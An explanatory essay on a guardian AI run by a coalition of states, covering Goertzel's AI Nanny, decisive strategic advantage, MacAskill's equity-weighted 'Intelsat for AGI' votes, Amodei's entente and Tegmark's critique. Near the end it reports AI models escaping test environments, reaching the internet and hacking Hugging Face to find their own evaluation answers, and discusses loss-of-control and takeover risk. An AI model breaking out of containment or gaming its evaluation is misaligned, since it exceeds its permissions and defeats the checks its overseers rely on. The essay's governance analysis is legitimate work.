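# A guardian AI controlled by a coalition of states: excluded nations and defecting members

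## What a coalition-controlled guardian AI would be

A guardian AI is a proposed superintelligent system, far more capable than any human at intellectual work, with a limited protective job. It would prevent catastrophes, such as an attack with an engineered virus, and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. The idea has circulated since at least 2011, mostly as a way to gain time until people understand advanced AI better.

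Early descriptions of a guardian AI are vague about who would give it orders. In the coalition-controlled version, a group of allied states builds the guardian together and decides what it may do. The rest of the world is protected by it, or subject to its power, but has no vote in those decisions. Excluded states may see it as an instrument of domination and resist, perhaps by force. Coalition members may also disagree over its use, and one of them may leave the coalition or try to use the guardian for its own advantage.

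### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, described a fairly specific version of the idea in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He worried that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, while governments are too slow to keep track. He thought that halting technology was impractical, and that a massively superhuman AI that reliably respected human values was even further off, since nobody knew how to make one. As a stopgap, he proposed an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans do) somewhat above the human level, which would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to build the superhuman one.

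Goertzel places the Nanny about as far above humans as humans are above apes, which is more than "somewhat" suggests. It would draw on worldwide surveillance, online and physical, and command a huge force of robots, with connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and building systems. Its goals would limit this power. It would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals, from rapidly raising its own intelligence, and from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would also have to stay open to thoughtful people who suspect that it has misread its instructions. Besides protection, its tasks would include ending disease and the scarcity of basic goods. Within 200 years it would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

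The handover explains the metaphor, since a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. But Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, admits that the figure of 200 years is somewhat arbitrary, and he would consider launching the Nanny again if the hard problems were still unsolved by then. He also allows for a Nanny that forever prevents the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence rapidly advances beyond human understanding. A state outside the coalition therefore has good reason to ask whether the guardian would be temporary or permanent.

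A coalition would also have to rewrite at least one of the limits. Goertzel's design has the machine refuse whatever most of humanity would oppose, so it might refuse the orders of allied states that have a minority of the world's people. Those states would presumably replace humanity's consent with their own, which would remove the main protection the design gave everyone else.

He says little about the politics. He concedes that installing a Nanny would take something like a world government, which might come about through one party acting without permission or through closer cooperation among the most powerful governments than exists today. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, describe a mixed route, in which most of the world integrates peacefully and then brings in the remaining "rogue states" by force. They compare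 this to how nuclear-armed states deal with countries that try to build their own bomb. The comparison fits a weak outsider but is little help with one that already has the bomb.

Goertzel's case assumes that a Nanny is much easier to build than a fully trustworthy superintelligence. Turchin and colleagues report that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed this, objecting that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. The objection is plausible because an order to prevent dangerous technologies doesn't specify which technologies are dangerous or how much harm is acceptable in stopping them, so the system needs a good grasp of human values to decide. It must also keep interpreting the order as its makers meant it, even though it is more intelligent than they are. And because it resists changes to its goals, an early mistake may be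 permanent.

Goertzel had answered a cruder form of this complaint. He argued that the really hard problem is keeping goals stable while a system radically rewrites itself, and that the Nanny avoids this by hardly rewriting itself. That still leaves the problem of stating the goals correctly in the first place, which he calls tough and without a perfect solution. He replies only "Oops" to the worry that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after the launch.

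A weaker guardian might be easier to trust. Turchin and colleagues sketch several, including a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI, a network of narrow systems acting as "AI police", and a large international project whose AI relies more on stored knowledge than on flexible reasoning. They think only Goertzel's version brings back the full difficulty of controlling a superintelligence. However, the simpler designs may fail against a rival superintelligence built in secret. The political questions about a coalition are most acute if the technical problem is solved and the guardian is both strong and does what its controllers tell it.

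### Decisive strategic advantage

A guardian AI can do its job only if nobody can stop it, including states with nuclear weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this position a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined in 2014 as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025).

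The argument starts with AI systems taking over AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect figures on this from the leading US companies. At Anthropic, the AI share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

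This enlarged workforce builds better AI, which enlarges the workforce again. But good ideas get harder to find, which slows the loop. Economists express the balance as a number r, the returns to research effort. Progress slows over time if r is below 1, keeps its pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues use estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at the present rate would take about five weeks.

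Acceleration of this kind makes a short lead count for more. Suppose that two projects follow the same path three months apart. If the leader is moving ten times as fast as projects do today, the follower lacks what would now be thirty months of progress. It is still only three months behind on the calendar, however, and will reach the same point unless the leader uses that time to stop it. The example therefore doesn't support the stronger view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the "dominance doctrine", which holds that past this threshold any gap can only grow and even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

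The coalition could use the interval to disarm everyone else. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, review the fear that advanced AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, either by finding and destroying an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by running a missile defence that stops every missile. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, imagine a project that rapidly builds an army, disarms other powers without bloodshed, and keeps them from superintelligence through sabotage, persuasion or force. They call this speculative, but plausible given how fast technology might move.

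The leader might instead outproduce the others without attacking anybody. If AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn output into more labour, which makes more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and its share of world output approaches 100%. But countries that trade freely grow as one unit, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the rest if the rest traded with one another. A bloc with more than half of world output could, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

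The same reasoning applies within the bloc. If 51 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology, or commitments that AI makes credible, might hold the winners together, and members of a guardian coalition would have to rely on such ties.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, models whether leads of this sort last. It follows the gaps between two competing economies in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it, and in hardware. In the simplest case, the lead grows by itself when β × ρ is greater than λ₁ × λ₂. Here β is how strongly deployment improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology spreads deployment, and the two λs are the rates at which imitation and a saturated market close the gaps. If imitation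 closes the technology gap at 15 per cent a year and saturation closes the deployment gap at 20 per cent, then β and ρ need only be 0.2 each (0.04 against 0.03) for the leader to pull away, even without an intelligence explosion. Those values are low, but no historical evidence fixes the real ones, so Sytsma lets both range from 0 to 1. The model also assumes that AGI works reliably and can replace human labour perfectly. Across the simulations, some early leads fade and others compound into extreme dominance. A follower gains much more from the same effort by intervening early than by waiting.

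So decisive strategic advantage is a hypothesis. MacAskill and Hadshar say it depends on the speed of AI progress, its scale (how long the rapid phase lasts, and so how capable the resulting systems become), and its concentration (how far the leading project can advance without outside suppliers and partners). Each is open to doubt. Large training runs can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues find that a software-driven explosion may be impossible if useful experiments need ever more computing power as models grow. They judge that automation has not yet crossed the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably close. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Others expect espionage to eliminate any lead. Governments may well try this. The Center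 for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

As of December 2026, US companies have the strongest models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. At the current pace of progress, a lead of that size is valuable but not decisive. If the speed, scale or concentration falls short, a coalition that tries to build a guardian may end up with a very capable AI but no power to enforce its mandate.

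### Who controls it, and for whom

If a single state builds the guardian, its government gives the orders and every other country is an outsider, even close allies. Other countries might still check that state by threatening war, or by withholding parts that chipmakers need, until it shared its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone with enough computers run it). MacAskill and Hadshar think such threats are less likely to work against a coalition, which would have more military power, fewer potential adversaries outside it, and perhaps the entire supply chain for advanced chips. Joint control adds checks inside the project, which is much of its appeal, but weakens the checks that outsiders can apply.

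A body representing everyone, such as an agency of the United Nations, would have no outsiders, though a state could still lose every vote that mattered to it. Turchin and colleagues remark that a UN agency strong enough to control AI worldwide would amount to a world government built for that purpose. What counts in telling these arrangements apart is the power to decide. If every country has a seat and nine of them hold all the votes, the guardian belongs to a coalition with guests. (A private company could also get there first, but MacAskill and Hadshar expect its government to step in and take over once the stakes became clear.)

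A guardian AI can belong to a coalition in several senses, and different parties may have each kind of control. Whoever holds the weights, the chips and the buildings owns the guardian in the plainest sense. Whoever directs it chooses the rules that the AI follows, settles what they mean in doubtful cases, and amends them. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that by default the project's governing board would have this authority, and with it control over the AI and the systems that it goes on to build. A member that has the data centres on its soil might have only one vote among many on the board but be able to switch the AI off in a crisis. The developers could also deceive both the owner and the board by hiding an override. Goertzel thought that developers would hesitate to do this, because people who suspected them would probably capture and torture them for the password. He also recommended open,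 international and democratic development as a safeguard.

The guardian can protect a country that owns no part of the system and has no say in it, for example by stopping an engineered virus elsewhere. It would also watch that country's laboratories and might close one.

In a simple case, nine allied states, the founding members, set up a guardian AI and share in its most important decisions. They need not be equals; one may supply most of the money and computers. Two states are outside the coalition. The excluded rival is large and nuclear-armed, and its own AI programme is some months behind the coalition's. The excluded bystander is small and could not threaten the nine even if it wanted to. The number nine is arbitrary, but big enough to allow for factions and majority votes.

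The coalition tells both outsiders that the guardian will only ever prevent catastrophes. Both have reason to fear hegemony, meaning that the nine could set the rules for others long term, whether or not they consent. The rival can act against this while its missiles still work. The bystander can complain, look for a patron or ask to join. The corresponding danger among the nine is defection, in which a member breaks the joint arrangement for its own advantage, either from inside or by leaving. In the real world there would also be outsiders of middling strength and outsiders who band together.

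## Why give control to a coalition rather than one state or all humanity

The case for a coalition starts from the worry that whoever builds the first AGI may end up governing the world, even if nobody planned it. MacAskill and Hadshar raise this worry about AGI projects in general in a January 2026 piece for the research organisation Forethought. The controllers of a guardian strong enough to do its job would be in the same position.

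### How a research project becomes a government

The argument has four premises:

1. Engineers can make an AGI follow whatever constitution they give it. (If they can't, it matters much less who ran the project.)
2. The project's governing board has the last word on that constitution.
3. AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, which is enough for a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Nobody outside stops the project in time.

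If all four hold, the project decides for a period what happens to everyone else. It could give the power back, for example by publishing the model weights or handing them to political leaders, but only if it chose to.

The third premise is the weakest, and MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that nobody can rule it out. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) says he has become more hesitant about such projects, partly because he now thinks a muted intelligence explosion is more likely. The second premise describes a default, which a project could change by restricting what its board can do.

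Proponents think that governments should be in charge from the start of a project that may turn into a government. Nobody designed company boards to wield political power, and by default a chief executive or the largest shareholders would control a private AGI. The governments should be democracies, and several are better than one because the most important outcome to avoid is a single ruler. The rules should be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after a set number of years, because nobody yet knows how to design a good world government and AGI could help work it out.

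However, an expiry date is useful only if somebody can enforce it. A board that no outsider can resist could ignore the date, so the interim rules protect people only if the members can hold one another to them.

### Four leaders and a 20 per cent chance

MacAskill and Hadshar use what they call a very simplified model to argue for control by several governments rather than one. Suppose that at any one time there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses or is actually malevolent. A project under one leader then has a 20 per cent chance that its leader tries to make it autocratic. If *n* leaders would have to act together to do that, the chance is 0.2ⁿ, which for four leaders is 0.16 per cent.

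The 20 per cent chance that a given leader has authoritarian aims is a guess, but the comparison doesn't depend much on the exact figure, and turnover in office makes the comparison more favourable to the coalition. Over five successive leaders, a single country has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one with authoritarian aims. The chance that four countries all have such leaders at the same time, in at least one of five rounds, is 0.8 per cent.

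But *n* is the number of leaders who must agree, which may be far smaller than the number of members. If nine equal members decide by simple majority, any five can control the outcome, and the chance that at least five of the nine have authoritarian aims is about 2 per cent. That is twelve times the risk with four leaders who must all agree, but a tenth of the risk with one leader. This result fits a more modest claim in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, that the median leader in a group of democracies is much less likely to want authoritarian rule than a leader picked at random.

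Multiplying the chances also assumes that they are independent, but democracies tend to decline together. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The 44 include the United States and the United Kingdom, two of the eight countries that MacAskill and Hadshar consider most likely to take part. American elections have held up so far, but the report's measure of Congress's power to constrain the president fell by a third in one year.

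In the model, the risk is much higher if democracies tend to go through bad periods together. Suppose they do so a fifth of the time, and each leader has a 60 per cent chance of authoritarian aims during those periods and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. The average is still 20 per cent, but the chance that all four leaders have such aims rises to 0.2 × 0.6⁴ + 0.8 × 0.1⁴, or about 2.6 per cent, sixteen times the original figure. Ebenezer Dukakis, who commented on the note, suggests one way this could happen. People often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so once national elections decide who controls a global project, they may merge into a single contest that one movement can win everywhere.

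However, would-be autocrats usually want power for themselves, and four of them might distrust one another too much to seize power together.

The most serious problem is that MacAskill's own plan gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes and settles most questions by simple majority. On those questions *n* is 1, and the risk is back at 20 per cent however many partners have seats. The biggest decisions need a two-thirds majority and the consent of most founding members, so the protection depends on whether the United States could use its control of ordinary business to get round the other members. A coalition in which no member can act alone might plausibly cut the risk of autocracy by a factor of ten, but not by more than a hundred, as the simple model predicts.

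### Why not a global democracy?

MacAskill and Hadshar's least controversial reason for leaving out most of the world is that the United States would never agree to give up so much power. Pushing for global control might even lead it to proceed alone. Recent politics supports them. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". A government with that view is unlikely to share control with its allies either. MacAskill makes his coalition acceptable to Washington by offering it a majority of the votes, but that majority undoes the multiplication.

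They also argue that extending control from a coalition to all humanity would bring little gain. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. They want more people represented because a wider range of moral views makes it more likely that at least some decision-makers are thoughtful. But the number of people is a poor measure of the range of their views. A thousand people drawn at random from the whole world might well hold a wider range of views than several hundred million citizens of rich allied countries.

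By the same arithmetic, a coalition looks hardly better than a single democracy. MacAskill's nine proposed founding members have about 760 million people, a little more than twice the population of the United States. On a scale where each tenfold increase counts equally, that difference is about a third of a step. Nearly all of the coalition's advantage must therefore come from its lower risk of autocracy.

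MacAskill and Hadshar's most controversial reason is that a global democracy might turn authoritarian. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31 per cent. But 31 per cent is also the median for all 24 countries in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), where support ranges from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India. MacAskill and Hadshar probably weighted each country by population, which makes India about two-fifths of the total. Weighting by population is reasonable if every person would have one vote, but the contrast would largely disappear if every country had one vote instead.

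The answers are also a weak guide to what people would choose. Majorities in every country surveyed said that representative democracy is a good system too, according to Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* (2024). When interviewers asked people what would improve democracy in their country, no more than 1 per cent in any country proposed replacing it with an undemocratic system.

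A better reason to doubt giving control to a world assembly of states is that most votes would belong to governments that don't face free and fair elections, whether votes were allotted by country or by population. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and find that 74 per cent of the world's people live under autocratic rule.

### Four other ways to share control

A project led by the United Nations would give the excluded rival a seat and therefore less reason to steal the weights or attack the data centres. MacAskill concedes that it would be more legitimate than his coalition and more likely to include China, but he objects that it would need larger concessions to authoritarian countries and could stall in the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

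Bostrom (2025) adds in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that international organisations are often slow, that none of them runs a leading AI project, and that one with staff from nearly 200 countries would struggle to keep secrets. A UN project could solve some of these problems by hiring a company to build the AI, as MacAskill's coalition would. It would be harder to keep the weights secure while so many governments demand to inspect the work.

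The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, would rather have no guardian for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit that some models in use in 2025 already exceeded, and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about half a million dollars, outside monitored buildings. An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Other states would join for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions.

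A coalition is attractive because it includes the two strongest rivals, Washington and Beijing, without requiring either to trust the other with a superintelligence. They only have to verify that nobody is building one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025) models this on wartime alliances between enemies, such as the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. But those parties could see the invading army, whereas Washington and Beijing do not yet agree that superintelligence threatens them both. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will is missing. They also want the halt to come before AI can automate AI research, which leaves little time as of late 2026.

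In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and that neither governments nor AI companies control. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player can settle for a smaller, safe reward. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each power, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each will then slow down only if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. The powers therefore need assurance about each other's actions, which requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe.

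The comparison fails if a power expects a lead to bring dominance. If racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth more than 10, each side would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back, so trust no longer helps. Trump's remark suggests he sees the contest this way.

An assembly could still shape what a guardian is for. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore describes a global consultation through AI chatbots, then online deliberation, then national assemblies that feed into a global one convened by the UN. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for online discussions in 2022, which is some evidence that the online deliberation is practicable. The resulting constitution would have the same force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for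 ignoring.

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to setting values and to judging afterwards whether officials acted properly, but too slow and unspecialised to diagnose a technical incident. They could still set the limits of emergency action in advance. This division of labour seems right for a guardian that may have to act within hours.

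Bostrom's own proposal is the closest to current arrangements. Private companies would build AGI, people and governments worldwide would buy shares in them, and the host government would regulate them while promising not to seize them. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent each, which would give them votes, profits and a reason not to sabotage the companies. He relies on property law because it is old and tested, and because powerful people everywhere would lose money if a government broke it.

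He concedes that China might run its own projects anyway. The weak point is the host government, which could halt the company's work or restrict what it sells abroad. It would also be strongly tempted to take over a company that held a decisive strategic advantage. Shareholders in other countries would then have a legal claim against a government that nobody could force to pay.

### What a coalition gains and loses in legitimacy

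A coalition can claim to represent more than one electorate, and its members have the standing to object to each other's decisions. These advantages over a single state mostly benefit people inside the coalition. To the nine-tenths of humanity outside it, nine governments they did not choose may look no better than one, and may seem more like an alliance against them than a safeguard.

Unlike a UN-led project, the coalition would lack the consent of most states. Its advantage is that its members' governments answer to voters, which most of the world's governments don't. That gives the coalition's own citizens a reason to accept its control, but it doesn't give citizens of Kenya or Brazil, who also elect their governments, a reason to accept having no vote.

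The American-Chinese agreement has less democratic backing than a guardian coalition, since one of its two leading states is an autocracy and the council would start with only two members. But those two states give up the same thing they ask others to give up. A guardian coalition has more to justify because it forbids others to build what it keeps for itself.

A citizens' assembly would resemble humanity far more closely than any group of allied governments, but its members would be unelected, and voters could not remove them for a bad decision. A coalition could gain some of the assembly's legitimacy by letting it write the guardian's limits and review the guardian's actions, provided that the governments accepted rulings against them.

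A coalition would distribute influence about as unequally as shareholding does. Bostrom compares models by the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. He puts world stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, and an American state project at 0.96 even if all Americans had equal stakes. By the same method, MacAskill's nine countries, with a little over 9 per cent of the world's people, score about 0.91. However, the coalition would give rich and poor citizens of member states the same vote, while shareholding would let rich citizens of excluded states buy influence.

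## Proposals for a joint AI project among allied democracies

In a joint AI project, several governments together develop a model and decide what it may do. So far, governments have cooperated closely on AI without doing either.

One way for allied democracies to cooperate is to share access to AI models. A country with access can use a model, but somebody else built it and can take it away. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe how this happened to Europe in 2026 in *Access is Not Safety*. On 2 June, the American company Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Ten days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, and access returned only after Washington lifted the order on 1 July.

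In a supply-chain pact, members help one another get chips, minerals and machines and may keep them from rivals, but each member's companies still build their own AI. Under common regulation, members agree on how to test models and report accidents. Regulators may be able to block a dangerous model, but they don't choose what a safe one is used for.

Of these arrangements, only a joint project gives several states a formal share in setting a guardian's instructions. Looser arrangements could still help allies prepare for one. Allies that already control chips together have something to bargain with, and shared tests would help them judge whether a joint model was safe.

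### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan for a joint project is MacAskill's, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, and calls it "Intelsat for AGI". He describes the plan as work in progress and is sure that many of the specifics are wrong, but they are still worth examining because small differences in the rules change who can do what.

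The nine founding members come from two groups. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance, and already have ways to share secrets. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply things chipmakers can't do without. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but is not a founder, because MacAskill wants China to join later as an ordinary member and thinks leaving Taiwan out makes this more likely. The project would therefore depend on Taiwan for chips without giving it a founder's vote.

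Members invest money and receive equity, and voting power follows equity:

| Holder | Share of equity | Right to vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Not specified for non-members |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it doesn't train frontier models without permission and doesn't attack members. Countries in good standing get some benefits without having to join.

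Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine).

The two-thirds voting requirement may not restrain the United States at all. Companies and individuals can buy part of the 23 per cent, but they can't vote. If non-voting shares don't count, the United States, with 52 per cent of the equity, has two-thirds of the votes by itself whenever voting shares make up 78 per cent of the equity or less. The nine founders hold 67 per cent, so the United States would need support only if other countries voted with more than 11 per cent. If every share counts, the United States needs another 14.7 per cent. Its eight partners hold 15 per cent between them, so it would need either all of them or some of the later investors.

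The partners' protection depends on the test of founders, which lets any four founders block a major decision, even though the eight partners hold less than 2 per cent of the equity each on average. However, the draft treaty that MacAskill appends to the plan leaves this test out and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission is probably an oversight, but a treaty signed with that wording could give one country control of every decision.

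The draft's list of major decisions includes the choice of company to build the AI, limits on the constitution that the AI follows (such as a ban on loyalty to any one country or person), the deployment of a model, the release of its weights, amendments to the treaty, and whether an outside country is in good standing. It doesn't include the size and timing of training runs, or what the AI works on inside the project before deployment. That internal work would matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion. If "deployment" means release to outside users, the United States could have a huge number of copies do military research without asking anyone, within the constitution's limits.

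Members also agree to stop training frontier models outside the project, though the draft treaty is less strict. It lets a member train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, but only with the project's approval and under oversight that checks whether the model is gaining the ability to do much AI research by itself. The threshold is a thousand times higher than the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed American-Chinese halt, and the project could change it as algorithms improve.

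The restriction gives the project a monopoly, which MacAskill considers one of the project's two main sources of value, the other being that the project makes it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. A developer with no close competitor can slow down at dangerous moments, favour the less harmful uses of AI, and guard the weights more easily. To get far enough ahead, the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt.

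MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. If the founding countries alone covered 67 per cent of such a run, in line with their equity, the United States would pay $520 billion and its partners about $19 billion each on average. Larger runs would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill would gladly accept that in return for more control over the pace of development, including the ability to stop and start it.

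The trade makes sense only if the project actually pauses. If it is twelve months ahead of a rival that never slows down, it can pause for twelve months in total before the rival catches up. But it would be under pressure to use that time for something else, because each month of pausing shortens the lead that makes the guardian effective.

Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding states. Kill switches and divided model weights would help guard against an American takeover. The treaty would be provisional, and its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

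### Why the United States might join, and why others might

MacAskill wants the other democracies to form a group first and then negotiate with the United States together. A small group can agree quickly, and eight governments negotiating together can offer or withhold more than any one of them could alone.

Allied countries can offer the project money, talent and priority access to the most advanced chips. Their researchers, and some of the best American ones, may grow reluctant to help build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant. Shared control might keep both groups working and make them more willing to accept burdensome security rules. The allies could also refuse to supply the project's rivals, and the project's own orders would be large enough to make up for chipmakers' lost sales.

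If that isn't enough, the allies could withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from the United States or sell them to China instead. They could also close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or start a rival programme, which MacAskill calls an "Airbus for AGI" after the European aircraft maker. He mentions that some countries might threaten cyberattacks or war.

Most of these threats look far-fetched today, but MacAskill argues that governments will behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that they may soon lose all power to whoever builds it. If American leaders see AI as something like electricity or the internet, they may join mainly to share the cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will pay much more to secure the project, and desperate allies will make more believable threats. He thinks a joint project is more likely in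 the second case, but that the second case is less likely to occur than the first.

An American government that expects an intelligence explosion would also see far more value in having superintelligence to itself, however. The allies' strongest threat would also take time to work. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, American data centres would keep running on the chips they already have. An embargo that takes two years to do damage would not deter a country that expects to reach superintelligence in one. The allies therefore have most influence early, before American leaders are convinced that superintelligence is so valuable, but that is also when they have least reason to risk a break with the United States, which protects them.

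MacAskill also replies that he is asking for little. The United States would still decide most things, so weak threats might be enough to bring it in. He is probably right, but an American majority would also remove much of the protection against autocracy that a coalition is meant to give. A realistic version would have to require the United States to give up little money or daily control, while setting strict rules for a few decisions. This makes the draft treaty's lack of a test for founding members more serious.

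The partners have an easier choice. If the United States would otherwise go ahead without them, they can accept a small share and a joint veto, or have no control and perhaps no share of the benefits. Some might prefer to wait for better terms, but if a country waits too long, its machines and engineers may no longer be needed.

MacAskill favours a joint project only tentatively, for three main reasons. A project with nine governments would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one, and might therefore fall behind competitors or make dangerous mistakes. More people would have access to its secrets. It would also concentrate more power in one organisation than well-regulated private companies would.

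### The entente

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a looser coalition in 2024, which he called an entente. Democracies would secure their supply of chips, build more powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. Their lead would give them military superiority, and they would offer to share the benefits of AI with any country that supported them. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the contest. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, with democracies permanently dominant. Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) quotes the central passage of the proposal and criticises it.

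In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei still wants such a coalition, for much the same reason. He thinks a country three years behind in AI might be as outmatched by a leading one as medieval swordsmen by a Second World War army. Members would share chips freely, deny them to adversaries, and defend one another with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence. He now gives more attention to safety. Members would coordinate their rules on the risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.

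But he doesn't propose a jointly owned model. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and companies would keep building AI under government supervision. He worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and wants each to check the other. This is a serious argument against a state monopoly like the one MacAskill proposes, though his own company would lose its independence under one.

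The entente leaves open who would control a guardian. The strongest models come from American companies, so if one of these models became powerful enough to act as a guardian, its developer and the US government would control it. The allies would have access, a defence agreement and perhaps some influence through the chip supply, but no vote on its instructions unless they had negotiated one beforehand.

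### A race that nobody wins

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the entente would probably end with machines in charge. He calls the race to AGI a suicide race because both sides lose massively if either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser. He thinks that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety to win. He also expects developers to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, so whoever builds it first will lose control of it.

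The last step matters most, because if the winner can control its AGI, the contest is an ordinary arms race, however unpleasant. Amodei agrees with Tegmark that AI could take over, but expects that this can be prevented. Tegmark's evidence in 2024 was mostly that alignment research had made too little progress. He objected that companies train models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things.

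Events in July 2026 give Tegmark's view some support. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic then found three cases in which its models had got into outside organisations' systems from test environments that should have had no internet access. But OpenAI had turned safeguards down, and Anthropic had misconfigured its environments. The incidents show that leading companies can be careless with capable models, which fits Tegmark's account of a race. They are weaker evidence that a careful developer couldn't keep control.

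Noosphere89, a commenter on Tegmark's post, argues that the dispute depends on which disaster is more likely. Suppose that racing carries a probability L of losing control of AI but otherwise prevents permanent authoritarian rule, while holding back avoids the risk of losing control but leaves a probability A of such rule. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing is better whenever L is less than A. The commenter puts Amodei's L at 5 to 25 per cent and guesses that his A is 50 to 75 per cent, which makes racing clearly better. Tegmark considers it highly unlikely that anyone will solve the control problem in time, so his L must be well above half, and racing looks like a very bad choice.

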